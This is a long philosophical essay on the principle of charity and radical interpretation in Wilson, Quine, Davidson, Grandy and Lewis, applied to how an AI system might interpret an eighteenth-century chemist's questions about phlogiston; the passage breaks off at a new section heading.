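# The Principle of Charity and Radical Interpretation in AI Systems That Answer Human Questions

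## What an interpreter has to work out

Under the principle of charity, someone interpreting a speaker's words should prefer an interpretation that makes most of what the speaker accepts true, or at least reasonable. Two philosophers of language developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. W. V. O. Quine used it in a thought experiment about translating a wholly unknown language, and Donald Davidson made it central to what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out a stranger's meanings and beliefs together, knowing neither in advance. An AI system that answers people's questions has the same task. People usually don't notice this, because they and the system divide the world into much the same things. The task becomes hard when a question depends on a word that has no counterpart in the system's own picture of the world.

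### Three questions about phlogiston

Suppose that an AI system with a good knowledge of modern chemistry receives three questions from a chemist of the eighteenth century:

1. Can a mouse live longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air?
2. Does a metal lose phlogiston when it burns?
3. How much phlogiston does charcoal contain?

The chemist is the asker. The system is the answerer, and so would be anyone else who had to understand the questions and reply.

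Chemists of the time thought that everything that burns contains a subtle fluid called phlogiston. The notes to Le Moyne College's *Oxygen, an Element in Air* explain that, in this theory, a burning body released its phlogiston into the air, and a fire went out when the surrounding air could hold no more. The chemists thought that animals released phlogiston by breathing, and that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy substance, its calx. They believed that heating the metal in open air drove off the phlogiston and left the calx, and that heating the calx with charcoal returned the phlogiston and restored the metal. According to modern chemistry, there is no phlogiston; a burning metal takes up oxygen, and the calx is the metal's oxide.

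The mouse question nevertheless looks easy, and Joseph Priestley, the English clergyman and chemist, settled it by experiment. He had collected a gas by heating mercuric oxide with a burning lens. On 8 March 1775 he shut a full-grown mouse in a vessel with two ounce-measures of this gas. He reckoned the mouse would have lasted about a quarter of an hour in common air. It lasted half an hour, and though it seemed dead when he took it out, it revived by the fire. Priestley put little trust in mice, since another might have lasted half an hour in common air, so he also measured how much "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) the gas would take up. He concluded that the original gas was between four and five times as good as common air. Common air is about one-fifth oxygen, so a modern chemist would expect roughly that figure from nearly pure oxygen. Priestley named the gas "dephlogisticated air" because,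 according to phlogiston theory, a gas that could take in so much phlogiston must have held very little to begin with.

The question about the burning metal is harder for the answerer. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796), Priestley still defended the view that metals lose something when they burn. He granted that they also gain something, which adds to their weight. But iron heated under a lens gave off a strong smell, and it produced inflammable air when moisture was present, so he concluded that some constituent of the iron was escaping, which he called "phlogiston". *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* sets out the standard argument against this view, which is that weight measurements show the metal taking in oxygen and losing nothing. A modern answerer is therefore inclined to say "no", but a bare "no" would leave the asker thinking that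 the metal keeps its phlogiston.

The charcoal question is worse still, because asking "how much" phlogiston it contains assumes that it contains some. Priestley had reasons to assume this. Charcoal turns a calx back into a metal, so he inferred that it must contain whatever the calx had lacked. He also thought that phlogiston came in amounts, and that two specimens of mercury could look and behave alike while containing different proportions of it. If he were told "none", he would conclude that charcoal lacks an ingredient that iron and sulphur contain, and any percentage he was given would be a figure for some other substance.

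The same mistaken theory lies behind the wording of all three questions, so it is not obvious why they should fare so differently. Explaining this requires a few terms. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that exist according to a theory or a system's model of the world. The eighteenth-century chemist's ontology includes phlogiston, but the answerer's does not. A referent is the thing, stuff or property that a word picks out, and a candidate referent is something in the answerer's ontology that the asker's word might pick out. A truth condition is what the world must be like for a sentence to be true. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example "it's raining", which is true if and only if it is raining. To ask a yes-or-no question is to ask whether such a condition holds. A reading is one assignment of referents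 and truth conditions to the asker's words.

Even the easy question has several readings. If "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, the answer is yes, and Priestley's mouse is evidence for it. If the phrase refers to any air that is free of phlogiston, it covers all air, including common air, because phlogiston doesn't exist. The answer is then no, because the mouse will do equally well in either. If the phrase refers to air from which someone has removed phlogiston, no such air exists, and the question is about nothing. The last two readings are closer to the dictionary sense of the word, but they don't pick out the gas Priestley had in the jar.

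### Belief and meaning come together

To choose among such readings, an interpreter has to work out what the asker believes and what the asker's words mean together, rather than settling one before the other. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates this with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may use the words as you do and have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches and has made no mistake about the boat.

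The interpreter has observed only that the companion holds a certain sentence true. His holding it true depends on both what he means by it and what he believes about the world. The interpreter could infer either one from the other, but has observed neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a starker case, also from Davidson, in which a speaker regularly calls emeralds "blue". Her utterances fit two readings. She may believe, correctly, that emeralds are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds.

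Priestley's own record contains an example of each kind. In early March 1775, before the experiment with the mouse, he told a friend, Dr. Price, that the gas from the mercury compound was common air. He was expressing a false belief in ordinary words, and an interpreter who made the remark true by taking "common air" to include oxygen would hide his error. Within days he found that the gas was better than common air, and in his published account he admitted the mistake and attributed it to a fixed notion that no air could be better. His statement that mice live longer in dephlogisticated air should probably be treated in the opposite way, since there an unfamiliar word seems to express a true belief.

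The solution is to fix one of the unknowns provisionally. Davidson described his method in 1973 as "holding belief constant as far as possible while solving for the meaning" (quoted in Lewiński, *The Paradox of Charity*, 2012). The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, works out which meanings would make that so, and revises as more evidence comes in. This assumption is a form of the principle of charity.

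### Wilson's rule

The principle got its name from Neil L. Wilson, who introduced it in 1959 in an article mainly about something else. According to Siantonas (2023), Wilson's aim was to rid metaphysics of "bare particulars", individuals considered apart from all their properties, and for that he needed an account of how a name attaches to its bearer. He imagines a man called Charles who makes exactly five assertions containing the name "Caesar":

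- Caesar conquered Gaul.
- Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
- Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March.
- Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar).
- Caesar was married to Boadicea.

The interpreter understands every other word Charles uses but knows no Roman history. To find out whom "Caesar" names, she is to examine all the individuals in the universe and choose the one who makes "the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". The husband of Boadicea, a British queen who led a revolt against Rome about a century after Caesar's death, makes one of the five statements true. A soldier who merely marched across the Rubicon behind his general also makes one true. Julius Caesar makes four true, so the interpreter chooses him.

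Charles still has a false belief under this rule. "Caesar" has one referent throughout, rather than a separate one chosen to make the fifth statement true, and the fifth statement is false of that man. If Charles asked how long Caesar's marriage to Boadicea lasted, the answerer could tell him that the man he has in mind never married her. His question would rest on an error but still be about somebody, whereas it is less clear whether the charcoal question is about anything.

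Wilson also states his rule in two ways that can give different results. "The largest possible number" requires only a plurality, so a candidate that fits two statements out of five is the referent if no other candidate fits more. Yet Siantonas reports that Wilson goes on to treat the name as a description of the one individual of whom *most* of the statements are true. Under that version two out of five is too few, and the name refers to nobody. Caesar, with four, is the referent under both versions. The results could easily differ for "phlogiston", if the best candidate in modern chemistry fits only a minority of what the chemists believed.

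Siantonas finds no direct justification for the rule in Wilson and reconstructs two on his behalf. The first is that use gives words their meaning, so if no one fits Charles's use of the name exactly, the nearest fit is the best that anyone can do. The second treats Charles as holding a small theory about Caesar whose sentences also serve as definitions, so that asserting "Caesar conquered Gaul" works like stipulating "let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul". This second defence suits phlogiston rather well, since chemists introduced the word to state a theory. But both defences depend on Wilson's assumption that the interpreter already understands the rest of the vocabulary. That assumption is safe enough for "mouse" and "candle", but less so for "calx" and "pure air". Priestley observed in 1796 that his opponents had based a whole new nomenclature on their theory, which everyone now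 had to learn to read their work.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that for Wilson, being the best fit is part of what makes Caesar the referent, not just a clue to a referent that something else has already settled. This matters for an answerer because a method of guessing referents can be good even if it sometimes fails, whereas a single wrong referent is a counterexample to a rule about what reference consists in.

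Jackman also extends the rule beyond names and applies it to all of a speaker's commitments, not just the statements the speaker makes. These commitments are the sentences the speaker accepts or would accept if asked, including those taken for granted. An answerer needs this extension because someone who only asks questions has not asserted anything. The charcoal question doesn't state that charcoal holds phlogiston, but the asker is plainly committed to that claim. Simple counting no longer works, however, because a single belief brings endless commitments. Anyone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on. Jackman therefore replaces the count with a weighted total, which gives the most weight to the convictions a speaker would be slowest to give up.

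### Charity towards arguments

Many people know the principle of charity as advice to debaters to take an opponent's argument in its strongest form before attacking it. The debating principle resembles Wilson's rule, and *A New Approach to Charity* suggests that it may owe some of its acceptance to the prominence of charity in other fields, but its rationale is different. Lewiński traces the classic version to Michael Scriven, who in 1976 told readers to make the best rather than the worst of the material they were studying, partly out of fairness and partly because an author can easily repair a weak formulation. A critic applies this kind of charity after understanding the words. Trudy Govier, whom Lewiński follows here, points out that a critic who withholds it may be unfair or imprudent but can still understand the argument. For Davidson, by contrast, charity is "not an option", because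 an interpreter who does not assume broad agreement cannot begin to interpret.

Ralph Johnson objected that a critic who takes Scriven's advice seriously becomes a co-author, building an argument from someone else's bare outline. Walton and Reed similarly complained that a charitable critic who fills in unstated premises may credit an arguer with a premise he never endorsed.

Something similar can happen to a question. A considerate answerer might reply to the charcoal question with the proportion of carbon in charcoal. That quantity has a definite value, and the asker might be glad to learn it, but he did not ask for it. Charity in the sense of courtesy could at most justify offering the figure alongside an answer. To present it *as* the answer, the answerer would have to show that "phlogiston", as the asker uses it, refers to carbon.

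### Choosing a referent or changing the question

The question is whether charity is a principled way to choose referents or a license for the answerer to rewrite what people ask. It looks principled in Wilson's example, where Charles and his interpreter agree that there are such things as people, and two interpreters with the same histories of Rome would arrive at the same count. It looks much less so with phlogiston, because the candidates come from the answerer's ontology and the answerer also decides which of the asker's commitments are true. Davidson openly says that his interpreter matches a speaker's sentences to conditions that obtain "in our own opinion". He also holds that when other people think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to place the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts. If he is right, an answerer who would rather reinterpret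 the chemist than correct him has broken no rule.

Anyone who thinks charity is principled has to show that it constrains the answerer more tightly than this. Given the chemist's commitments and the chemical facts, the rule would have to yield oxygen as the referent in the mouse question. It would also have to be able to yield no referent in the charcoal question, even when the answerer has a tidy substitute.

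## Collecting evidence of what the asker's words mean

Wilson's interpreter understood every word Charles used except one name. Quine removed that help in a thought experiment he called radical translation, in which a linguist has to write a manual for translating into English a language that no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help her, and can observe only what happens around the speakers and what they do and say in response. Quine admitted that real linguists don't work like this, since they can nearly always find a chain of people who speak the neighbouring languages. He wanted to know how much of a translation rests on evidence and how much comes from the translator. This distinction also matters to an answerer, because anything it adds to the chemist's question without evidence may change the question.

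### Gavagai

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She provisionally translates the whole utterance as "Lo, a rabbit" because that is what she would have said herself. She can't test this translation just by listening. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so a listener would never learn that he would have accepted the other two. The linguist has to put sentences to him and see whether he agrees.

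The linguist must be able to recognise her informant's words for "yes" and "no". Suppose he answers her queries with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat his own remarks back to him and provisionally take the word he uses more often as "yes", since people mostly agree with what they have just said. She can also reply to his remarks with each word in turn, and the one he takes more calmly is probably "yes". If everything she builds on her guess goes badly, she can revise it.

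Now she can ask "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits, owls and empty grass. A run of assents proves little, because if the sentence meant that somebody was away tracking a giraffe, the informant might assent to it all day, whatever was in front of him. She needs cases in which seeing a rabbit changes his answer, and Quine built this requirement into a definition. A stimulation is the pattern of light reaching the eyes, together with whatever reaches the other senses, over a short fixed period. A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if there is a stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent if he received σ′ and was asked S, and would then assent if he received σ and was asked S again. Exchanging "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and together the two make up the sentence's stimulus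 meaning. "Gavagai" is a good match for "Rabbit" if their stimulus meanings are nearly the same.

The situations in which an informant assents to "Gavagai?" won't exactly match those in which the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?" Quine imagines a local fly that stays near rabbits. An informant who spots the fly above a blur in the grass will assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who knows nothing about the fly, has no reason to say "Rabbit". One could say that the fly has become part of what the sentence means, or that the informant knows more about rabbits. Quine thought no experiment could decide between these explanations, because widely shared knowledge affects people's assent in the same way that meaning does.

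Quine calls a sentence observational to the degree that its stimulus meaning stays the same from one speaker to the next. "Red" is highly observational and "Rabbit" slightly less so. "Bachelor" is hardly observational at all, since whether a speaker says it on seeing a man's face depends on what the speaker knows about the man's marital status.

This scale partly explains why the chemist's questions differ in difficulty. "That's dephlogisticated air", said of a jar in the laboratory, is fairly observational among chemists. Colleagues could check the results of Priestley's test with nitrous air, and an opponent of phlogiston would have said "That's oxygen" of much the same jars. A linguist who watched both men at work could pair the two sentences without understanding either theory. She couldn't do this with "phlogiston", because a chemist who believed he had collected some would still have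 had to argue for it, and a colleague could look at the same jar and disagree. According to Quine, many terms of theoretical science are like this. They have no stimulus meaning that speakers share, and they depend on many connections with other sentences, none of them decisive. Most of the evidence for what "phlogiston" meant is therefore other things that chemists said.

### Dividing sentences into words

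So far the linguist has translated only a few whole sentences. To translate the rest of the language, she cuts what she hears into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and guesses at English equivalents for the words and for the ways of combining them. Quine calls these guesses *analytical hypotheses*.

Some evidence constrains them. They should reproduce the translations of observation sentences that she already has. They should also keep her translations of the words for "not" and "and", which she can identify from behaviour alone. Adding "not" to a short sentence reverses speakers' assent or dissent, and speakers assent to two short sentences joined by "and" exactly when they would assent to each. Sentences that the speakers accept whatever happens should preferably translate into English sentences that English speakers also accept whatever happens.

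After that, the linguist relies largely on her own habits. Matching "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" as sentences does not show that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speakers' assents fit either translation. Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of reference begins here. English has a short word for the whole animal, so in practice she assumes that people who live among rabbits have one too.

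Quine also observes that a sentence can have a good translation even if some of its parts have none. English speakers can translate "for the sake of" into a language that has no equivalent of "sake". An answerer could likewise translate "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" without translating "phlogiston". This works well for the mouse question. But chemists also spoke of "phlogisticated air", which was mostly nitrogen, and a chemist who knew the theory could work out roughly what the phrase meant the first time he heard it. An answerer that learns each compound as a separate idiom misses what the chemist knew about how the parts contribute to the meaning.

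### Startling falsehoods and obvious truths

An ingenious translator could attribute almost any belief to the speakers. Quine limited this with the maxim that when an assertion looks "startlingly false", the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. He reasoned that, beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more probable than a silly speaker, and he cited Wilson's principle of charity in a footnote to that remark.

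The maxim also applies within a single language. English speakers normally take one another's words at face value, but if someone answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners assume that he has taken the question in two senses, not that he believes a contradiction. Quine dealt similarly with reports of peoples who accept sentences of the form "p and not p". Such a report depends on having correctly translated two of their words as "and" and "not". The evidence for that translation was that the speakers used the words as English speakers use "and" and "not", and it fails if they assent to an apparent contradiction.

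He allowed exceptions to the maxim. A translator may attribute to a whole people the belief that all rabbits are reincarnated men, if avoiding this would make the rest of her translation manual much more complicated. But the more exotic the belief, the more suspicious she should be of the translation.

In 1970 Quine summarised the policy, as it applies to logic, as "save the obvious". As Parent (2008) explains in *Quine and Logical Truth*, he used "obvious" in a behavioural sense, in which a sentence is obvious if speakers by and large assent to it without hesitation. If someone standing in the rain won't assent to a sentence, the translator has a reason not to translate it as "It's raining". Simple truths of logic are obvious in this sense, and longer ones follow from them by obvious steps, so a translation manual on which people deny them is almost certainly a bad one. Parent adds that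 hesitation seems to come in degrees, and if it does, so does the acceptability of a translation.

These rules only require the translator to avoid readings on which the speaker denies what should be obvious to him, given what he can see and has learned. The role of oxygen in burning was not obvious to a chemist trained in phlogiston theory. His claim that metals contain phlogiston is false, but he had reasons for it and nobody could refute it by looking. An answerer can therefore interpret him as holding a false theory of combustion without breaking either the maxim or the later rule. If a reading had him denying that charcoal burns, Quine would tell the answerer to look for a different one. But Quine gives no comparable reason to interpret "phlogiston" as referring to something real just to make the chemist's claim true.

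### Which sentences a speaker holds true

Davidson asked a similar question, but his interpreter produces a theory that gives a truth condition for every sentence the speaker could utter, whereas Quine's linguist produces a manual that pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives a small example of such a theory for German. One axiom assigns snow to the word "Schnee", and another makes "ist weiss" true of a thing if and only if the thing is white. With a rule for combining the two, the theory implies that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A limited number of axioms can thus cover an unlimited number of sentences, much as a speaker with a limited vocabulary can understand sentences he has never heard.

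The interpreter tests the theory against evidence that Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes as the sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, and the circumstances in which he does so. An interpreter can often tell that a stranger accepts a sentence from the way he insists on it or acts on it, without knowing what it means. Davidson therefore thinks he can start with this evidence without assuming the meanings he wants to explain.

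His standard example comes from *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and at noon on Saturday it is raining near Kurt. The interpreter collects more cases of this kind from other speakers on wet and dry days. If they hold the sentence true when it is raining near them and not otherwise, she has support for a hypothesis:

"Es regnet", spoken by *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

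Davidson's interpreter needs evidence for the hypothesis, even though it looks obvious to anyone who knows German. The interpreter can't rely on knowing the language, or on any evidence already described in terms of meaning or translation.

A hypothesis about when a sentence is true can be correct without giving the sentence's meaning. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson had two replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the hypothesis has to follow from axioms, and an axiom that assigns grass to "Schnee" gives the wrong truth condition when somebody points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee!" Second, a truth condition should also hold in circumstances that never arise. If snow were some other colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green. For the same reason,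 an answerer can't test a reading of "phlogiston" on one question alone. A reading that produces a "yes" to the question about burning metal also has to work for the question about charcoal and whatever else the chemist says with the word.

As a first approximation, the interpreter assigns each sentence a truth condition that, in her own opinion, obtains just when the speaker holds the sentence true. She then has to correct it. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" while a neighbour's hose is spraying his window. The interpreter can see how he was fooled, so she keeps rain as the truth condition and treats his remark as a mistake, even though "it is raining or a hose is hitting the glass" would fit his behaviour more closely. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson tells her to maximize agreement subject to simplicity, hunches about social conditioning, and what common sense and science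 say about "explicable error".

The same consideration points the other way for the companion who called a ketch a "handsome yawl". Nothing about his eyesight or his view would explain a mistake, so he probably uses "yawl" differently, though "handsome" needs no reinterpretation. In fog, it would be reasonable to decide that he had misidentified the boat. An interpreter could also wait until a real yawl went by. If the companion called that one a "ketch", he had probably learned the two words the wrong way round. Davidson says that people interpret each other this way constantly and without reflection, and that they can do so because the rest of the conversation is not in doubt.

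The chemist's belief in phlogiston looks like an explainable error, since a fire seems to give something off and Priestley could smell whatever was leaving his hot iron. Under Davidson's procedure, an answerer can therefore interpret the chemist as holding a false belief, although philosophers dispute how much weight to give to making a speaker's beliefs true as opposed to making them explainable.

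### When the speaker is asking

Both procedures depend on sentences that a speaker accepts. In Quine's experiment, the linguist asks the questions, and the informant's yes or no answers are her evidence. When a person consults an AI system, the person is the one asking. For example, a chemist who asks whether a metal loses phlogiston when it burns has neither assented to nor dissented from the sentence "A metal loses phlogiston when it burns."

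Davidson noticed this limitation but addressed it only in a parenthesis in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where he says a fuller theory would look to other attitudes towards sentences, including wishing one true and wondering whether it is true. He doesn't explain there how an interpreter would use wondering as evidence, and she can't use it the way she uses holding true. Kurt's acceptance of "Es regnet" varies with the rain, but people wonder whether it is raining whatever the weather, usually when they can't see outside. Quine made a similar concession about speech in general in a 1992 passage that Raatikainen quotes. He said that what people say often has little to do with their visible surroundings, because they have "ongoing projects and unshared past experiences".

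A person who asks whether a sentence is true normally doesn't think he already knows, so a reading that turns his question into one whose answer he plainly knew is probably wrong. Suppose a chemist as well informed as Priestley asked whether metals lose phlogiston when they burn, and an answerer took "phlogiston" to mean weight. On that reading, the chemist was asking whether burning metals become lighter. Priestley accepted that they become heavier, so such a chemist would have had no reason to ask. The answerer can therefore reject the reading even though the chemist has asserted nothing. This inference fails if the asker is setting a test, because he then asks questions whose answers he knows.

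The wording is also evidence. "Lose phlogiston" suggests that the metal contained some, since a thing can hardly lose what it never had. The suggestion is fairly weak, because an opponent of the theory could ask Priestley the same question in a debate. An answerer can check by imagining that the asker adds, "or is there no such thing?" This would sound natural after the question about burning metal, but after "How much phlogiston does charcoal contain?" it would sound as though he had changed his mind halfway through. The charcoal question therefore shows that this chemist believes in phlogiston, which his question about the metal had left slightly open.

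It also helps to ask which answers the asker would accept, and why. Priestley took the smell of hot iron as evidence that something had left the metal, and the metal's gain in weight did not change his mind. An answerer that assumes weighing the metal would settle the question for him has misunderstood what he is asking.

The asker's purpose matters too. In Quine's example, an informant may dissent from "Gavagai?" with a rabbit's ears in plain view, because he thinks the linguist wants to go hunting and the rabbit is in no position for a shot. Likewise, the same question about the metal could come from someone who has a calx and wants to know what to add to get the metal back, or from someone drafting a reply to Priestley's opponents. An answer about charcoal and furnaces could satisfy the first asker, but the second wants to know which theory is right.

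Suppose that all three questions come from one chemist who follows Priestley, and that he isn't setting a test. From question 2, "Does a metal lose phlogiston when it burns?", and what surrounds it, an answerer could recover roughly these commitments:

| Commitment | Evidence for it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Metals can burn | The words "when it burns" | Very little |
| A metal contains phlogiston before it burns | The word "lose", supported by the charcoal question | He adds "or is there no such thing?" |
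| Phlogiston comes in amounts, and charcoal contains some | The charcoal question | He explains that he is borrowing someone else's terms |
| If the answer is yes, something leaves the metal, whatever else enters it | The answers he would accept | He treats a gain in weight as a "no" |
| Charcoal gives a calx back what burning took from the metal | What other chemists of his school wrote | He belongs to no such school |
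| The matter is open and worth settling | The fact that he asks | He turns out to be an examiner |

An answerer needs material like this before it can apply a principle of charity to a question. Modern chemistry confirms the first commitment and part of the fifth, since charcoal does turn many calxes back into metal, though it does so by removing oxygen. Most of the others are false or depend on something false. The fifth also has a different source from the rest. Neither the question nor the two that accompany it mentions a calx, so the answerer can attribute that belief to the asker only because it knows what such chemists generally thought.

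### One short message and a large library

A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, so it starts with far more evidence than Quine's linguist. Its training text may include Priestley's reports, his opponents' replies and two centuries of commentary, and the asker usually writes in a language the model already handles well. The model can also ask what the asker means. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), which finds Davidson's account especially interesting for designing machines that use language, notes that a radical interpreter can't directly ask for explanations because she and the speaker share no language.

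The model more closely resembles Quine's linguist after she has run out of sentences she can translate by observation. She can then settle among the speakers and learn their language as an infant would. This lets her tell them that something they believe is false, and pair their equivalent of "Bachelor" with the English word by noticing that the same situations prompt her to assent to both. But this way of pairing works only for sentences that people accept or reject afresh on each occasion. Quine holds that for most other sentences, including those of a scientific theory, she still needs analytical hypotheses, and that an equally fluent bilingual might pair those sentences differently. Similarly, a model may write equally convincingly about phlogiston and oxygen, but fluency in both kinds of chemistry doesn't determine which modern term, if any, corresponds to "phlogiston".

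The model often has less evidence than the linguist about the person in front of it. She can question her informant for as long as his patience lasts, whereas the model may have only one sentence. Today a sentence about phlogiston might come from a historian, a novelist checking a line of dialogue, or a pupil who has met the word in a textbook and supposes that phlogiston is a real substance. The table would be wrong for at least two of them. Quine's linguist varied her informants to filter out what was peculiar to any one of them, because she wanted the language of the community, but an answerer often needs to know those peculiarities. If it relies on the general record alone, it will take "yawl" to mean what most people mean by it, which is the mistake to avoid with Davidson's companion.

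An AI system answering a typed question often cannot see what the asker is looking at. It has text recording what people said about jars, mice and boats, but not the objects themselves. An attached photograph would help. Seeing the object matters a great deal for a phrase such as "this air", whose reference depends on which jar is on the bench. It matters much less for "phlogiston", because chemists had always explained that word mainly through other sentences, which libraries preserve very well.

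Like Davidson's radical interpreter, an AI system that interprets a person can't examine his brain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's version of radical interpretation with that of the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's interpreter may start from all the physical facts about a person, including what goes on inside him, but Davidson's has only behaviour. The paper is about the reverse case, in which people interpret AI systems, whose internal mechanisms researchers can examine. If the model's library supports two readings of question 2 equally well, further evidence about this asker has to come from his words, his circumstances or his reply to a question such as "Would you still say the metal had lost phlogiston if nothing had left it?"

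## Choosing what a charitable reading should maximize

After collecting a chemist's commitments, an answerer needs a standard for judging how charitably each reading treats them. Wilson counted how many of the speaker's statements a reading made true. Later philosophers proposed maximizing true beliefs, beliefs that anyone in the speaker's position would have held, good reasoning, or knowledge. These standards can lead to different referents for the same word.

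### True beliefs

Davidson's interpreter assigns truth conditions that make speakers "right when plausibly possible", by the interpreter's own view of what is right. Al-Khalfa, in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025), quotes this formula together with one of Davidson's reasons for it, that beliefs come in clusters. A chemist who believes that charcoal contains phlogiston must also believe that charcoal is a solid, that it burns, and much else, or there would be no reason to say his belief is about charcoal. An interpreter who attributes one belief to him therefore has to attribute many others, and she will share most of them.

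Critics complain that this rule explains away ordinary mistakes. Jackman considers a man who feels drops of water on his head in the street and says "It's raining", when an air conditioner is dripping on him. If "rain" in his language covered water from air conditioners, his remark would be true, so charity seems to favour that reading. Jackman replies that the man has other commitments. He would agree that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, and if he looked up and saw the drip he would say "That's not rain." The charitable reading would make both of these false, so the objection works only if the interpreter considers the remark by itself. The same reply covers Priestley's early claim that his new gas was common air, since a reading that made it true would make much else that he said about common air false.

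Jackman objects to Davidson on different grounds. The argument from clusters, if it works, shows that a speaker must be right about most things. Many readings could meet that condition, and the argument gives no reason to choose the one with the *most* true beliefs. Even a reading that made all the chemist's beliefs about phlogiston false could meet it, because he is right about mice, candles, furnaces and weights.

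To rule that out, an interpreter would need a principle that applied to each word separately. Båve formulates one in *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism* while discussing a different case, the view that numbers and other abstract objects don't exist and so ordinary talk about them is false. The principle would have to require, for every expression, that a sufficiently high proportion of the accepted sentences containing it be true. The argument from clusters doesn't establish anything so strong, so an answerer that insists on finding a referent for "phlogiston" can't appeal to Davidson's argument that speakers are mostly right.

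### Beliefs anyone would have had in the speaker's place

Richard Grandy proposed a different standard in 1973, which he called the principle of humanity. An interpreter should attribute to the speaker the beliefs she would have had in his place, including mistaken ones. In Grandy's example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who maximizes truth will decide that Paul is talking about the man in the garden and is right. Grandy's interpreter will decide that Paul is talking about the man with the water and is wrong, because anyone in Paul's place might have made that mistake, whereas nothing would explain how he knew about the man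 in the garden.

Grandy reasoned that people interpret one another largely to explain and predict what they do, and that an interpreter's best model of another person is herself. If Paul wants to meet a philosopher, he will walk towards the man with the water.

Jackman doesn't accept the party as a counterexample to charity. He thinks charity concerns semantic reference, which is what words refer to in a speaker's language, while Paul's case concerns speaker reference, which is whom Paul has in mind. "The man with a martini" can describe the man in the garden even though Paul uses it to refer to someone else. This is a fair defence of the theory, but an answerer has to care about both kinds of reference. If Paul asked what the man with the martini was called, he would want the name of the man in front of him.

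The principle of humanity has a more serious weakness. Jackman points out that imagining yourself in another person's place shows which attitudes they are likely to have, but not what their words mean. If you imagine meeting a bear on a mountain path, you can tell a lot about a startled hiker's beliefs and desires, but nothing about what "bear" means in the hiker's language. Likewise, an answerer that imagines a chemist's training in 1775 will expect him to accept "A metal loses phlogiston when it burns," but it still has to work out what would make that sentence true.

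### Lewis and Karl

David Lewis combined charity with several other constraints in a 1974 paper that has the same title as Davidson's, *Radical Interpretation*. His interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, but none of his beliefs, desires or meanings. Lewis wasn't offering a practical method. He wanted to know how the physical facts settle the other facts, and he proposed six constraints:

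- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for the life he has led.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** a finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of his sentences.
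- **Manifestation:** unless he has a reason to deceive, he is disposed to say what he believes.
- **The triangle principle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in her own.

A crude version of charity would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for evidence and training that might have led Karl into error. In his improved version, there must be some inductive method *I*, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that fits both parties:

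*I*(the interpreter's evidence) ≈ the interpreter's beliefs

*I*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

There must also be a set of basic values *V* that leads from each party's beliefs to roughly that party's desires. The match is only approximate because training can change the method and the values themselves. Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

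Under this version, an interpreter asks what a sensible person would have concluded from the chemist's evidence, and it was reasonable to conclude that a substance escapes during burning. Lewis adds that an interpreter should not ascribe to Karl beliefs of her own that he "has been given no reason to share". This restriction keeps an answerer from attributing modern chemistry to the chemist.

In postscripts to his 1974 paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) discusses a case that his original account handled badly. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If a factory defect means that the state lacks its usual causes and effects in one calculator, it is still the state of having that number in the register. Similarly, Karl may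 believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that normally amounts to that belief in human beings, even if nothing he does would lead an interpreter to attribute it to him. Lewis therefore changed the task to finding the best scheme for interpreting people of Karl's kind and applying it to Karl. An answerer can't examine the chemist's brain, but it can treat odd behaviour in one person as weak evidence against a scheme that works for everyone like him.

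### Good reasoning

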